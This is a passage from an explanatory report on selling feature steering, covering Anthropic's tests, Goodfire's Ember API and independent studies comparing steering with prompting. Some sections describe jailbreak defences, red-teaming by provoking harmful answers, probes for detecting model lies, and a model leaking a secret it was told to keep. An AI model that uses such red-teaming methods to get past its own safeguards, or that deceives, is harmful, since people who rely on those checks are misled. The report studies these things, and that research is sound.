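The abortion prompts moved answers about abortion across a range of 70 points and answers about immigration across 35, half as much. For the anti-abortion feature, the effect on immigration was 43% of the effect on abortion. The comparison is rough because it depends on the extremes of five handwritten prompts, but it suggests that off-target effects are not unique to steering. The model seems to connect the two topics whether it is prompted or steered.

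Prompting also produced odd results. Telling Claude that it was strongly against abortion produced fewer anti-abortion answers (68.05%) than telling it that it was generally against abortion (83.0%). The strongest prompt in favour of abortion rights led to 40.85% anti-immigration answers, compared with 16.3% for the milder version. These results are the best argument for steering in the comparison, because a control that moved opinions smoothly by a chosen amount would be an improvement.

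Anthropic judged steering and prompting comparable in how strongly and how precisely they changed the answers, but stressed that its experiments were limited. *AxBench* and other benchmarks later made the comparison on a larger scale. Even a tie was bad for companies selling steering, because customers could get the same precision by writing a paragraph of instructions.

### What a company could have done with the results

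An optimistic company could have built a small product on these findings by testing a few dozen features on its own model, discarding those with unwanted effects, and offering the rest as settings with fixed limits. The "Multiple perspectives" feature, set to 5, would have been a reasonable first candidate.

Anthropic wrote that companies would need to evaluate steered models carefully before deploying them, and its own evaluation covered only 29 features. If each feature needs testing like this, a seller can realistically offer customers only a few, far short of a catalogue of millions of concepts.

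For most firms in late 2024, waiting was the better choice, because steering required extra testing and had no clear advantage over a prompt. A firm that screens job applications, for example, might have turned up the "gender bias awareness" feature in the hope of fairer results. On this test, doing so increased gender bias and also age bias, which the firm might never have checked for. The experiment showed that prompts can have side effects too, but anyone in the firm can read a prompt and change it.

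The researchers didn't try a larger SAE, or steering only the answer and not the user's question. They also didn't try changing one feature only while another is active, which might have limited the effect to the right topic, or ask people to compare steered and unsteered answers. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 July 2025, according to its *Model deprecations*, so these options can't easily be tested on the same model now, and the case for steering might look different on a newer one.

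### No closure and no successor

Anthropic doesn't appear to have formally closed the Beta Steering API. It announced neither the API's launch nor its end in the API release notes for May to October 2024, and left it out of its first developer newsletter that July. If the API ran on Claude 3 Sonnet, it presumably ended no later than that model did.

Nothing on sale in 2026 resembles the Beta Steering API. No steering service appears in Anthropic's April list, *Available beta and research preview features* (2026), or in its *Claude Platform release notes* from mid-March to early November. Anthropic did use steering vectors in Claude Fable 5 that year, but not as a control customers could set.

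In its release notes for July 2026, Anthropic calls effort the main control for "steering" Claude Opus 5. Effort is a five-level setting for how much work the model puts into a task, and it does not involve features. In October, Anthropic released a version of its API without temperature, a number that developers had long used to make a model's choice of words more or less random. It advised them to guide the model's behaviour with prompts instead.

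## Goodfire's Ember, the steering API that was launched and withdrawn

Goodfire intended its customers to build businesses on steering, which Anthropic had not allowed its testers to do. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded the company in June 2024. Ho and Balsam had worked together at a recruiting startup, and McGrath had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks. Goodfire launched its steering API, Ember, in December 2024.

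In February 2026, Goodfire added a one-sentence notice to several old posts saying that it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API. A company that deprecates software wants people to stop using it and may soon switch it off. Goodfire gave no reason in the notice, but its head of product gave one on a podcast the same month.

### The Llama 3 preview

On 25 September 2024, Goodfire opened a website where visitors could chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and turn its features up or down. The company wanted people to find out for themselves what interpretability could and couldn't do. It also invited visitors to join a waiting list for a developer toolkit.

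The site suggested features to change, so visitors didn't have to guess at labels. For a token that the model had just produced, Goodfire estimated how much each feature had contributed to it:

score_i = Σ_t ∂(ℓ − ℓ̄) / ∂f_i(t)

Here f_i(t) is the strength of feature i at position t in the conversation, ℓ is the model's raw score for the token it chose, and ℓ̄ is the average raw score of all possible tokens. The derivative measures how fast the chosen token's score would rise relative to the average if the feature became slightly stronger. Subtracting the average excludes features that raise every token's score equally. Goodfire summed the results over all positions and listed the features with the highest totals.

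This is a better guide to steering than a label, because it starts from the model's output. But a derivative describes the effect of a very small change, and visitors usually made large ones. Goodfire's researchers guessed that some promising features did nothing because the model spreads some concepts over several layers. An SAE at layer 19 would then capture only part of such a concept, and later layers would add the rest regardless of the steering.

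Goodfire announced the site on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, in *[Linkpost] Play with SAEs on Llama 3*. One reader called it extremely impressive and said they had wanted something like it for a while. Readers there already knew what an SAE was, so their reaction is little evidence of how businesses would respond.

### Building with Ember

Ember opened on 23 December 2024 with two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire called it the first hosted API for this kind of interpretability work. Goodfire ran the model and the SAE on its own machines, so customers needed only an account and a few lines of code.

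A developer began by creating a variant, which was a base model plus a list of changes to its features, and which required no training. The developer then looked for features to change. Goodfire's *Accessing Features* describes a search that compared a phrase such as "formal writing style" with the features' labels. The developer still had to try a feature to learn whether it would make the model write formally.

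Developers could instead supply two sets of example conversations. Ember compared them and returned two groups of features, one for steering towards each set. In Goodfire's example, one set contained an ordinary polite reply and the other a reply in pirate talk. The developer could then sort the results by a written description, which would help if the two sets also differed in irrelevant ways.

Steering strengths typically ranged from −1 to 1. Ember stored each feature's highest recorded strength with the variant, so 1 probably represented that maximum. In the source code, the default mode, "nudge", uses addition, and the other mode, "pin", uses clamping.

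Ember also let developers make one feature depend on another, something Durmus and colleagues had not tried with Claude. In Goodfire's guide to conditionals, the model talks like a pirate only while a feature for whales is above 0.75. A condition could also stop the answer or run a piece of the developer's own code. Following the same pattern, a support desk might have written this:

```
variant = goodfire.Variant("meta-llama/Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct")
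angry = client.features.search("customer is angry", model=variant, top_k=1)
patient = client.features.search("patient, calm tone", model=variant, top_k=1)
variant.set_when(angry > 0.75, {patient[0]: 0.4})
```

The first line creates the variant, and the next two fetch the best match for each phrase. The last line raises the "patient" feature by 0.4 whenever the "angry" feature is above 0.75. Both numbers are guesses that need testing on real conversations. A developer who didn't know which features to use in a condition could describe the condition in words, and a tool called AutoConditional would write it.

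Finally, the developer sent requests to the variant. Ember accepted the same format as OpenAI's API, which many companies already used, so switching mostly meant changing the web address and the key. Each request included the feature changes in an extra field, so two users of the same app could have different settings. This solved a practical problem that Golden Gate Claude had left open.

The examples in Goodfire's *Quickstart* were less businesslike. One set the model to be funny whenever it talked like a pirate. The guide questioned whether the result was funny and suggested that the model might just be bad at pirate jokes. The next step cut off any answer that sounded too much like a pirate.

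### How Auto Steer chose features

Goodfire acknowledged that finding the right features at the right strength was hard in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B, so it offered a tool called Auto Steer. The developer typed a short request, such as "be funny" or "answer like a lawyer", and Auto Steer chose the features and set their strengths.

*Mind the Coherence Gap* describes Auto Steer as a beta and explains how it worked. The tool generated examples that showed the requested behaviour and examples that didn't, in effect applying the contrast method with machine-written examples. It then used the SAE to find features that distinguished the two groups, and searched for a good strength for each one. It returned a short list of features and strengths, which the developer could apply to a variant.

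Auto Steer avoided some of the problems with labels by choosing features based on their activity on examples of the behaviour. But machine-written examples of humour may share other traits, such as exclamation marks, and the tool would select features for those traits too.

Auto Steer also had to compete with ordinary prompting. A customer who typed "be concise and direct" could have put the same words in any chatbot's system prompt, so Goodfire needed the resulting list of features to work better than the prompt. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compared the two and reported a trade-off between getting the behaviour and keeping the model's abilities.

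### The case Goodfire made to customers

Ho made the sales argument a month before the launch, in Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. He wrote that developers spend hours adjusting a prompt, soon stop making progress, and break something else with each edit. He argued that a prompt is an indirect attempt to activate certain features inside the model, and that Goodfire's software let developers change those features directly. Under his proposal, customers would still write a careful prompt and use steering where it fell short.

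His first specific claim was that steering is continuous while prompting is discrete. For example, a prompt can ask for a concise answer, but a feature can be set to any degree of conciseness. He supported this with a chart of average response length at different steering strengths. Length is the easiest part of conciseness to measure, but a short answer may leave out something the user needed. He also overstated the contrast with prompting, since a prompt can ask for 50 words or 200.

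Goodfire published a second, more informative test on the day Ember launched. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while increasing the strength of a pirate-speech feature. Claude graded each answer from 0 to 100 on whether it was coherent and sounded like a pirate.

| Steering strength | What the answer was like |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech |
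| About 0.5 | Full pirate style; the grade rises sharply |
| 0.6 | Most facts correct, but the galaxy's size is wrong |
| 1.0 | Many facts wrong, with some quantities converted to knots and other nautical units |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim wrong; the grade is still high |

Users can adjust the steering strength as finely as they like, but the style changed abruptly at around 0.5, which left a narrow range for anyone who wanted a slightly nautical style. The loss of accuracy is worse for a business, because it began just above that point, well inside the usual range of −1 to 1. Goodfire said it didn't know how steering damages the model's recall of facts.

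The researchers also pointed out that Claude had kept giving high marks to entirely false answers, because nobody had asked it to check the facts. They were candid to publish this with the product, but the finding weakens any sales claim that depends on a model's grades for style and coherence.

Ho's second claim was about personas. A company with ten kinds of customer might want a different level of detail for each, and he argued that adjusting features was simpler than maintaining ten prompts, but he gave no measurements to support this. The company would still have to maintain ten sets of feature values, and the pirate test suggests that it would need to check each set for accuracy. A prompt template with one changeable line about detail would serve the same purpose, and staff could read it.

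He also imagined sliders that end users could move themselves, which are harder to copy with a prompt. His examples included 20% more balloons in a picture and fewer trumpets in a song. Goodfire later built something close to this for pictures. Paint with Ember, released in May 2025, let people paint concepts from an image model onto a canvas. In *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, Bissell (2025) showed it to engineers by giving a lion an open mouth and then adjusting how wide it opened. An artist can see at once whether the mouth is too wide, and an odd picture does no harm, but errors in a chatbot's advice are harder to see. Goodfire has since retired Paint with Ember.

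The boldest claim was that steering amounted to "zero data, no-code fine-tuning" and could do in minutes what would have taken months. Ho made one exception, for customers who wanted to teach the model new facts. His evidence was a screenshot of "Conscious Llama", a variant that discussed its own consciousness at length when the ordinary model wouldn't. The other example was a support agent that offers bigger discounts to angry customers, which he described but did not test. (It would also teach customers to be angry.)

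Ho supported this claim by saying customers had told him they were avoiding fine-tuning because they wanted to change prompts quickly and move to newer models as soon as they came out. That is also a good reason to avoid steering, since Ember's customers had to wait for Goodfire to train an SAE for each new model.

### Refusing jailbreaks

Goodfire was most excited about using conditional steering against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. When Ember detected features typical of a jailbreak, it would turn up the model's refusal feature. Goodfire tried this with jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and wrote that the method "drastically" increased resistance without affecting performance, speed or cost.

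Jailbreak resistance was the claim with the clearest business use, because companies worry about jailbreaks. Steering has an advantage over a prompt here, since the attacker can't argue with it. But neither the text of the announcement nor the accompanying guide, Goodfire's *Jailbreak Resistance*, gives the number of attacks that got through before and after steering. The number of harmless requests the steered model refused also matters, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score against jailbreaks.

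Later research supports part of the claim. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) tested SAE steering on four models against twelve kinds of attack and found that it balanced safety and usefulness at least as well as defences that work on raw activations. The promise of no loss of performance looks weaker, because *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that turning up refusal made a model more resistant but lowered its scores on several general tests, even on safe questions unrelated to refusal. Goodfire's condition could have prevented most of that damage by leaving the refusal feature alone in ordinary conversations. That would depend on the jailbreak detector's false-alarm rate, which Goodfire did not publish.

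The one clear accuracy figure in the launch announcement is for classifying text, not steering. Goodfire sorted financial text by sentiment using three features (partial ownership stakes, gradual improvement and business expansion) and got 75% right with little tuning.

### Missing features

Before release, Goodfire removed features connected with harmful content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filtered user inputs and model outputs. Most of the harmful features in these smaller models concerned graphic descriptions of crime. They came from the real chatbot conversations on which Goodfire had trained its SAEs.

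Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from the 8B model's SAE and 3.5% from the 70B model's. These figures include dead features, which never activate, so they don't show that the smaller model had more harmful features. Safety researchers could request access to the removed features, and Goodfire said it judged requests case by case.

The filter was a sensible response to the problem that Anthropic's scam email had exposed, but it could also have removed features that some customers needed. For example, some features that help a model write about violence presumably also help it detect violence, which a firm that moderates violent posts would need.

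### What it cost and who used it

During the closed beta, Goodfire's *Trial Pricing* listed $0.18 per million tokens for the 8B model and $0.88 for the 70B model, counting both input and output. By August 2025 the prices had about doubled, to $0.35 and $1.90, according to Contrary Research. Those prices were still unlikely to deter anyone, since a thousand support conversations of 1,000 tokens each would have cost $1.90 on the larger model.

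Goodfire restricted usage more tightly, limiting each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute across the whole API, enough for about 50 such conversations. A customer who ran the larger model at that limit continuously for 30 days would have used 2.16 billion tokens and paid about $4,100. Goodfire may have given large customers higher limits, but on the standard terms, about 20 organisations would have had to run the larger model at the limit all year to bring in $1 million.

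Contrary Research also reported that hundreds of researchers were using Ember and that the number of tokens it processed was nearly tripling every month. It gave no starting figure, so the growth rate doesn't show how much Ember was used. Its account of Goodfire also calls for some caution because it dates the first partnerships to before 2024, when the company didn't yet exist. The most concrete sign of use it mentions is a hackathon in November 2024, where more than 200 researchers in 15 countries worked with Goodfire's tools. They were experimenting with the API during a short event rather than running a product on it.

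At the launch, Goodfire named Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs as early partners. It also listed three uses, without saying which partner was pursuing each: raising a model's scores on safety tests by activating features, extracting scientific knowledge from specialised models, and studying how a model represents personal data. Only the first clearly involved steering.

Rakuten, a large Japanese online retailer, used Ember to detect personal data in a chatbot's conversations, according to Bissell. This use monitored the conversations without changing the model's answers.

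Haize Labs did use steering. It specialises in red teaming, or attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Its researchers could provoke harmful answers by pushing features up and down, and learn which parts of the model held those answers back. Off-target effects matter much less in this work, because nobody relies on the steered model's answers and a strange failure may be what the tester is looking for. But the market is small, and a red-teaming firm has no reason to leave steering switched on in a product.

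It's less clear what Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, did with Ember. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, its researchers tried to detect lies by Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two models Ember offered. SAE features worked less well than simple probes, which are classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. The finding was poor publicity for Goodfire, which was selling access to features, whether or not the features tested were its own.

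None of the three is known to have offered a steered model to its own customers. A year after the launch, Goodfire's *Customer Stories* said that companies were using Ember "in production", but by then the name covered much more than steering.

### From steering API to general platform

On 10 January 2025 Goodfire released the SAEs behind Ember for anyone to download. According to *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, the SAE for the 8B model is at layer 19 and has an average of 91 features active at a time, while the one for the 70B model is at layer 50 and has an average of 121. Goodfire had tested how well the SAEs steered by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet score answers from 0 to 10 for behaviours such as melancholy, anxiety and talking like a pirate. It described the method but didn't publish the scores.

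The release was generous to researchers, but it also made the API's survival less important to them, because anyone with enough computing power could now steer the same models without paying Goodfire. The company could still sell its convenient software and Auto Steer, but it could no longer sell the features themselves.

In April 2025 Goodfire added a note to the launch announcement from four months earlier. The company wrote that Ember had grown into a general interpretability platform, and it called the Llama version, which had been the product at launch, an early application and a "demo use case".

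Bissell still used steering in his talk that year. He gave a Llama model his email address and told it never to reveal the address. The model agreed, then revealed it as soon as he asked. He clicked on the word "confidential" in its reply, found a feature for discussions of sensitive information and raised it by about 60%. The model then refused. This is the best example of Goodfire's original promise, because the feature worked where the instruction had failed. But he showed it only once, and a company with a real secret would keep it out of the conversation.

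In the same talk he set Ember to monitor a feature about drinks and brands. When the feature became active during an answer about pizza, the software inserted an instruction to recommend Coca-Cola, and the model did. The feature was used only to time the instruction, which changed the model's behaviour as an ordinary prompt would.

### Deng's explanation

Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, discussed the API in February 2026 in *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an episode of Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers. Vibhu Sapra, one of the hosts, praised the company for shipping an API. Deng said Goodfire had tried steering with its first API and realised that it "still fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning". She said the company had then gone back to rethink its approach, and mentioned two researchers on the team she considered experts in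 steering.

Deng's remark is almost the opposite of Goodfire's original sales argument. In November 2024 the company was selling steering for cases where prompting fell short, and said it often made fine-tuning unnecessary. Deng had helped write the announcement that launched Ember, so she knew what the company had hoped for.

She gave no figures and didn't say when Goodfire reached this conclusion. She also had newer work to promote, and an old product's failure was a convenient way to introduce it. Still, companies rarely volunteer that their product did worse than the free alternative, and Goodfire knew better than anyone how customers had used Ember. Her account also fits the published record, since the pirate test had shown the loss of accuracy on the day of the launch.

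She suggested that part of the difficulty was the kind of behaviour that steering can change. Goodfire wanted steering to be useful for more than style, but getting a model to reason like a lawyer would take much more sophisticated methods and "breakthroughs" in how models learn.

### Kimi K2 in Gen Z slang

On the same podcast, Mark Bissell steered Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), roughly 14 times as many as Ember's larger model. Goodfire ran it on its own servers, and Bissell said eight Nvidia H100 chips were enough.

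Bissell asked Kimi to find out why a large codebase was running slowly and, while it worked, turned up feature 43205 at several layers. Kimi began to describe the code as "massive for real" and used Gen Z slang in both its reasoning and its answers, but it kept using its software tools correctly. Bissell said that only its manner had changed, although he had no unsteered run to compare it with. Goodfire had also found features for conciseness and for the choice of programming language, which he considered more practical.

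Bissell called the demonstration "pretty hacky" and fragile behind the scenes. Still, it showed that Goodfire could steer a far larger model than Ember had offered, and could do so in the middle of a task. This makes it less likely that Ember ended because modern models were too large to steer.

Sapra enjoyed it, but said it was not yet clear what anyone would use real-time steering for in production. He could imagine an API offering it as one more setting, and wondered whether people would leave it at the default.

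Bissell answered by recommending a paper from Goodfire's researchers on how steering relates to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a behaviour from examples in its prompt. He said one could almost write a formula for converting between the two. For example, if someone fills a prompt with examples of a forbidden behaviour, steering experiments can predict how many are needed before the model adopts it. Deng added that steering and in-context learning are formally equivalent in the limit.

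The equivalence between steering and prompting is scientifically interesting, but it leaves little commercial case for steering. If a given amount of steering corresponds to a given amount of prompting, steering has to be cheaper or more convenient, and prompting is already cheap and convenient. Bissell acknowledged that the equivalence has limits, since it depends on how one defines steering and models the situation. It may not cover every change a developer could make to a model's features.

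Deng then returned to Sapra's question. She asked the hosts to imagine going one step beyond present-day steering and turning a model into an expert legal reasoner almost in real time, with human feedback. She said it wasn't clear what the product would be, but it was "clearly very valuable". The other host, Shawn Wang, thought legal reasoning was a huge stretch. He said that to most people, steering meant making a model talk like Gen Z or love the Golden Gate Bridge.

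## Independent tests of steering against prompting

In February 2026, Deng said that steering had fallen short of prompting and fine-tuning, but she gave no figures. Outside researchers published figures the same month. *Mind the Performance Gap*, by Eitan Sprejer and four colleagues, compared Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool for turning a written request into a set of feature changes, with adding the same request to the prompt. Auto Steer changed the models' manner more than the prompt did, but it also made them much worse at answering questions.

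Other researchers had been testing SAE steering more generally since January 2025, mostly on small open models. Their results range from very poor to better than prompting, and depend heavily on how they chose the features.

### Auto Steer on exam questions

Sprejer and his colleagues wrote 14 requests. Ten were ordinary, such as to be funny, professional, concise or empathetic, and four related to safety, such as to be persuasive or misleading. They drew 171 questions at random from MMLU, the exam that Durmus and colleagues had used with Claude, taking three from each of its 57 subjects. For each request, both of the Llama models that Ember offered answered every question in four ways: without the request, with the request in the prompt, with Auto Steer, and with both the prompt and Auto Steer.

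The models had to write out their reasoning before choosing an option, so their writing could be graded. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, broke each request into a few weighted criteria and graded the answers against them. It also graded coherence on a scale adapted from one used to mark test-takers' writing.

| Model and method | Behaviour (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
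| 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

The averages combine requests for behaviours that exam answers already show with requests for behaviours they don't. Answers scored between 4.0 and 4.9 for being professional, diplomatic and technical even when nobody had asked for those qualities. Auto Steer could add little in these cases, and it did less harm. When steered towards "concise", "diplomatic" or "persuasive", the 8B model still got about 61% of the questions right.

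Exam answers contain almost no humour or emotion. Auto Steer typically raised scores for these traits from about 1 to between 4 and 5, but steering for humour cut the 8B model's accuracy to 32.2% and its coherence to 1.4. Steering the 70B model to be motivational cut its accuracy to 36.3%. The worst result for a seller came from "educational and accessible", roughly what a tutoring company would ask for. With that setting, the 8B model answered 24.7% of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing among four options, and the 70B model answered 62.0% correctly.

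Sprejer had seen the same loss of coherence a year earlier, in a week-long trial that used everyday prompts instead of exam questions. When Auto Steer was used to make the model creative, it responded to a request for a story about a magical forest by mostly repeating the word "ideas". A simpler method did better than Auto Steer on the 70B model in that trial. It searched for ten relevant features and let a language model pick three. How Auto Steer chose features may therefore have been part of the problem.

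### How much the exam result proves

The prompt in this test hardly worked, raising the 70B model's behaviour score by only 0.02 points, although Llama 3.3 70B can certainly be funny when asked. The exam format, which required written reasoning and an answer tag, probably kept the model from following the request. Prompting preserved accuracy partly because it barely changed the answers, so a customer who wanted a funny tutor would have got correct answers without the humour.

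The researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to the steering mechanism, not the requested style, because the prompted models stayed accurate. But those models mostly hadn't adopted the style, so their accuracy doesn't show that a funny answer is as likely to be right as a plain one. The 8B model's results with both methods combined are better evidence for this explanation. Adding the prompt to Auto Steer changed behaviour more than Auto Steer alone and also produced more correct answers. If the style had been reducing accuracy, more of it should have led to fewer correct answers.

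The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if it lacked a valid answer tag, so some of the lost accuracy comes from answers that didn't finish in the right format. Customers would mind these failures too, but they don't show that the model lost knowledge of chemistry. Coherence is also a weaker guide to correctness than the paper suggests. The correlation between the two was about 0.3 on both models, so coherence accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in whether an answer was right.

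Exam questions reveal errors that a grader of style would miss, as Claude did in Goodfire's own pirate test. Users rarely need an emotional answer about abstract algebra, but the researchers reasonably argue that real products make similar demands, such as adding empathy to medical advice.

A more serious limit is that they tried only Auto Steer's default strength. This was a fair test of the product, because most customers would have used the default, but not of steering in general. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) shows how much tuning can help. Raj used steering vectors made from contrasting examples, without an SAE, on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, he chose the strength that had the largest effect without lowering scores on three capability tests by more than a fixed amount. He then tested that same strength on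 new questions.

When Raj allowed a loss of 3 percentage points, 72.7% of the settings kept their effect and stayed within that limit on the new questions. With a limit of 1 point, only 37.5% did. So steering does not have to cause a 20-point fall, at least for behaviours like these. But settings that passed could still damage abilities outside the three tests, and their effects carried over unevenly to free-form writing, so a customer would have to test every setting on every ability they cared about.

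### AxBench and the weakness of SAE features

The best-known comparison appeared a month after Ember's launch. *AxBench*, mostly by researchers at Stanford, tested twelve methods on two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers used SAEs that Google had published for those models, and took 500 concepts for each test from the feature labels on Neuronpedia. This should have favoured SAEs, because an SAE feature supposedly represented every concept tested.

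Each method had to work the concept into answers to ten everyday instructions. For the steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. A language model scored the answers with the same three grades and harmonic mean that the researcher behind the Eiffel Tower Llama later adopted. For the prompting method, another model wrote a prompt tailored to each concept.

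| Method | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning that edits activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering vector trained on examples | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

By the same arithmetic as for the Eiffel Tower Llama, an average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the SAE-steered answers scored zero on at least one criterion. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma and 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE features averaged about 0.165 on both. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits the common experience that newer and larger models follow written instructions better and that nothing in SAE training improves at the same time.

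The researchers partly blame the labels. Neuronpedia's machine-written labels tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas, so the method often steered with a feature whose effect didn't match its label. To give SAEs a better chance, the researchers also used labelled examples to find the feature that best detected each concept. Those features were much better at detection but slightly worse at steering, averaging 0.157.

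Labels can't be the whole explanation, though. The difference-of-averages method computes its direction from examples of the concept, so it needs no label, yet it scored only 0.239. How a method finds its direction matters a great deal. ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a fixed direction, but it learns that direction by training the steered model to produce the example answers, and it scored far higher than both the labelled features and the difference of averages.

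The paper's cost figures also weaken the case for selling a catalogue of features. The trained methods used 144 examples per concept, and a language model wrote them for less than $0.00006 each, so the training text for a concept cost under one cent. An SAE is meant to spare the customer from collecting examples, but that saves very little when a model can write them. It would save more for a company that needed real examples, such as letters in its own house style.

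However, *AxBench* scores methods on getting a named concept into an answer, as Golden Gate Claude did with the bridge, and few companies need that. It also doesn't measure factual accuracy, so it would not have detected the kind of damage that Auto Steer caused.

### Choosing better features

Jørgensen and Hansen replied to *AxBench* in May 2026 with features they had labelled from Stack Exchange tags. On the larger Gemma model, features for several of the forums scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. These features nearly matched prompting on the grade for the concept alone, but prompting still had the higher overall score. Filtering features by their effect on the output added only a little. Most of the gain came from matching features to tags, so many SAE features had apparently already worked for steering but been mislabelled.

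The comparison with LoRA makes steering look somewhat better than it should. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from *AxBench*, where the concepts were different and often stranger. Prompting also improved on the new concepts, probably because "baseball" is easier to act on than a convoluted machine-written label, and LoRA would probably have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only 50 feature-and-tag pairs for each forum, from an SAE with about 131,000 features. A seller could offer 50 working settings, but that is a different product from a catalogue of everything in the model.

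They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that makes the model less useful in production. They value it mainly as a research tool, because changing a feature and watching the output is a good way to confirm what the feature means.

Better labels help, but a well-labelled feature does not necessarily steer well. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three small models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by whether a label predicted which passages would activate the feature, much as Goodfire had checked its labels, and steering by *AxBench*'s scoring.

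Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and their steering performance was 0.298. This measure compares the SAEs in pairs, and is 1 if the more interpretable SAE always steers better and 0 if it does so half the time. At 0.298, the more interpretable SAE steers better in about 65% of pairs, so a customer who chose between two SAEs by the clarity of their labels would do somewhat better than chance.

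Wang and colleagues then proposed a quick way to find features that steer. They strengthen one feature and measure how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changes:

ΔC = −log p(steered) + log p(unsteered)

Each p is the probability of the most likely next token. If strengthening a feature lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.4, ΔC is about 0.69. If the probability hardly changes, ΔC is close to zero, and the feature probably has little effect. Features with a large change in either direction are the candidates for steering. The measurement takes one run of the model with the change and one without, so a seller could screen thousands of features with little computation before testing any on full answers.

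| Model | No selection | Best earlier selection method | Selection by ΔC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The paper puts the improvement over the earlier method at 52.52%. That number appears to be the difference between two percentages, each measured against no selection. Comparing the last two columns directly gives gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, which are still worthwhile. But the scores remain low, since *AxBench*'s prompts had scored above 1 on the larger Gemma, although with different concepts.

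Among the selected features, the link between interpretability and steering almost disappeared, with a correlation of 0.08 that could easily be chance. That is awkward for a company that sells steering through features with readable labels. ΔC can find features that have an effect, but it doesn't show what the effect is, and the clarity of their labels doesn't help rank them.

### Missed medical emergencies

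Many buyers would pay more for fewer mistakes than for a change of tone. Steering might correct a model's wrong output when its activations contain the right answer. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical triage, the sorting of urgent cases from routine ones. They used 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, flagged 65 of the 144.

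Given a random hazardous case and a random harmless one, a probe trained on the same model's activations would rank the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. The researchers then trained an SAE, found 3,695 features associated with hazards and clamped the top 20 to their average level in the hazardous cases the model had caught. This corrected none of the 79 missed hazards and made none of the 65 correct answers wrong. Doubling the level made no difference.

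Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. A simpler explanation is that the steering was too weak. Templeton and colleagues usually had to go well beyond a feature's natural maximum to get an interesting effect, whereas Basu and colleagues used average values. Their SAE was also poor by commercial standards. They trained it on about 63,000 activations from the 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its features were active on a typical token, compared with 121 in Goodfire's SAE for the 70B model. Its failure is weak evidence against a good SAE.

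A plain steering vector did better. The researchers subtracted the average activation on missed hazards from the average on caught ones and added the result at high strength. This corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. They seem to have computed the vector from the same cases they tried to fix, so it would probably do worse on new patients.

The gap the researchers wanted to close was also smaller than it looked. The paper compares the probe's 98.2% with the model's 45% detection rate, but these are different measures, so subtracting one from the other isn't meaningful. The 45% came from a keyword search for responses that raised the alarm, which missed advice phrased in the third person, such as telling someone to contact the patient's doctor. A better search raised the measured detection rate to 73%. The probe had still found useful information that steering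 mostly failed to use, and the researchers propose running it as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person.

### Answers that recover from steering

Models sometimes counteract steering while they are answering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday things while strengthening an SAE feature for an unrelated topic. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Its second attempt was mostly about probability but included a stray reference to the optics of refraction.

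Llama 3.3 70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% the new attempt was better. The four smaller models improved their answers after a restart less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The researchers used Goodfire's SAEs for the Llama models and found 26 features linked to the restarts with Ember's search tool. Setting those features to zero made restarts about a quarter less common.

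The restart is largely a reaction to the text already written. When the researchers gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it restarted more often than the steered model did and nearly always succeeded. But the preceding text only partly explained how the steered model stayed on the subject afterwards, with the steering still on.

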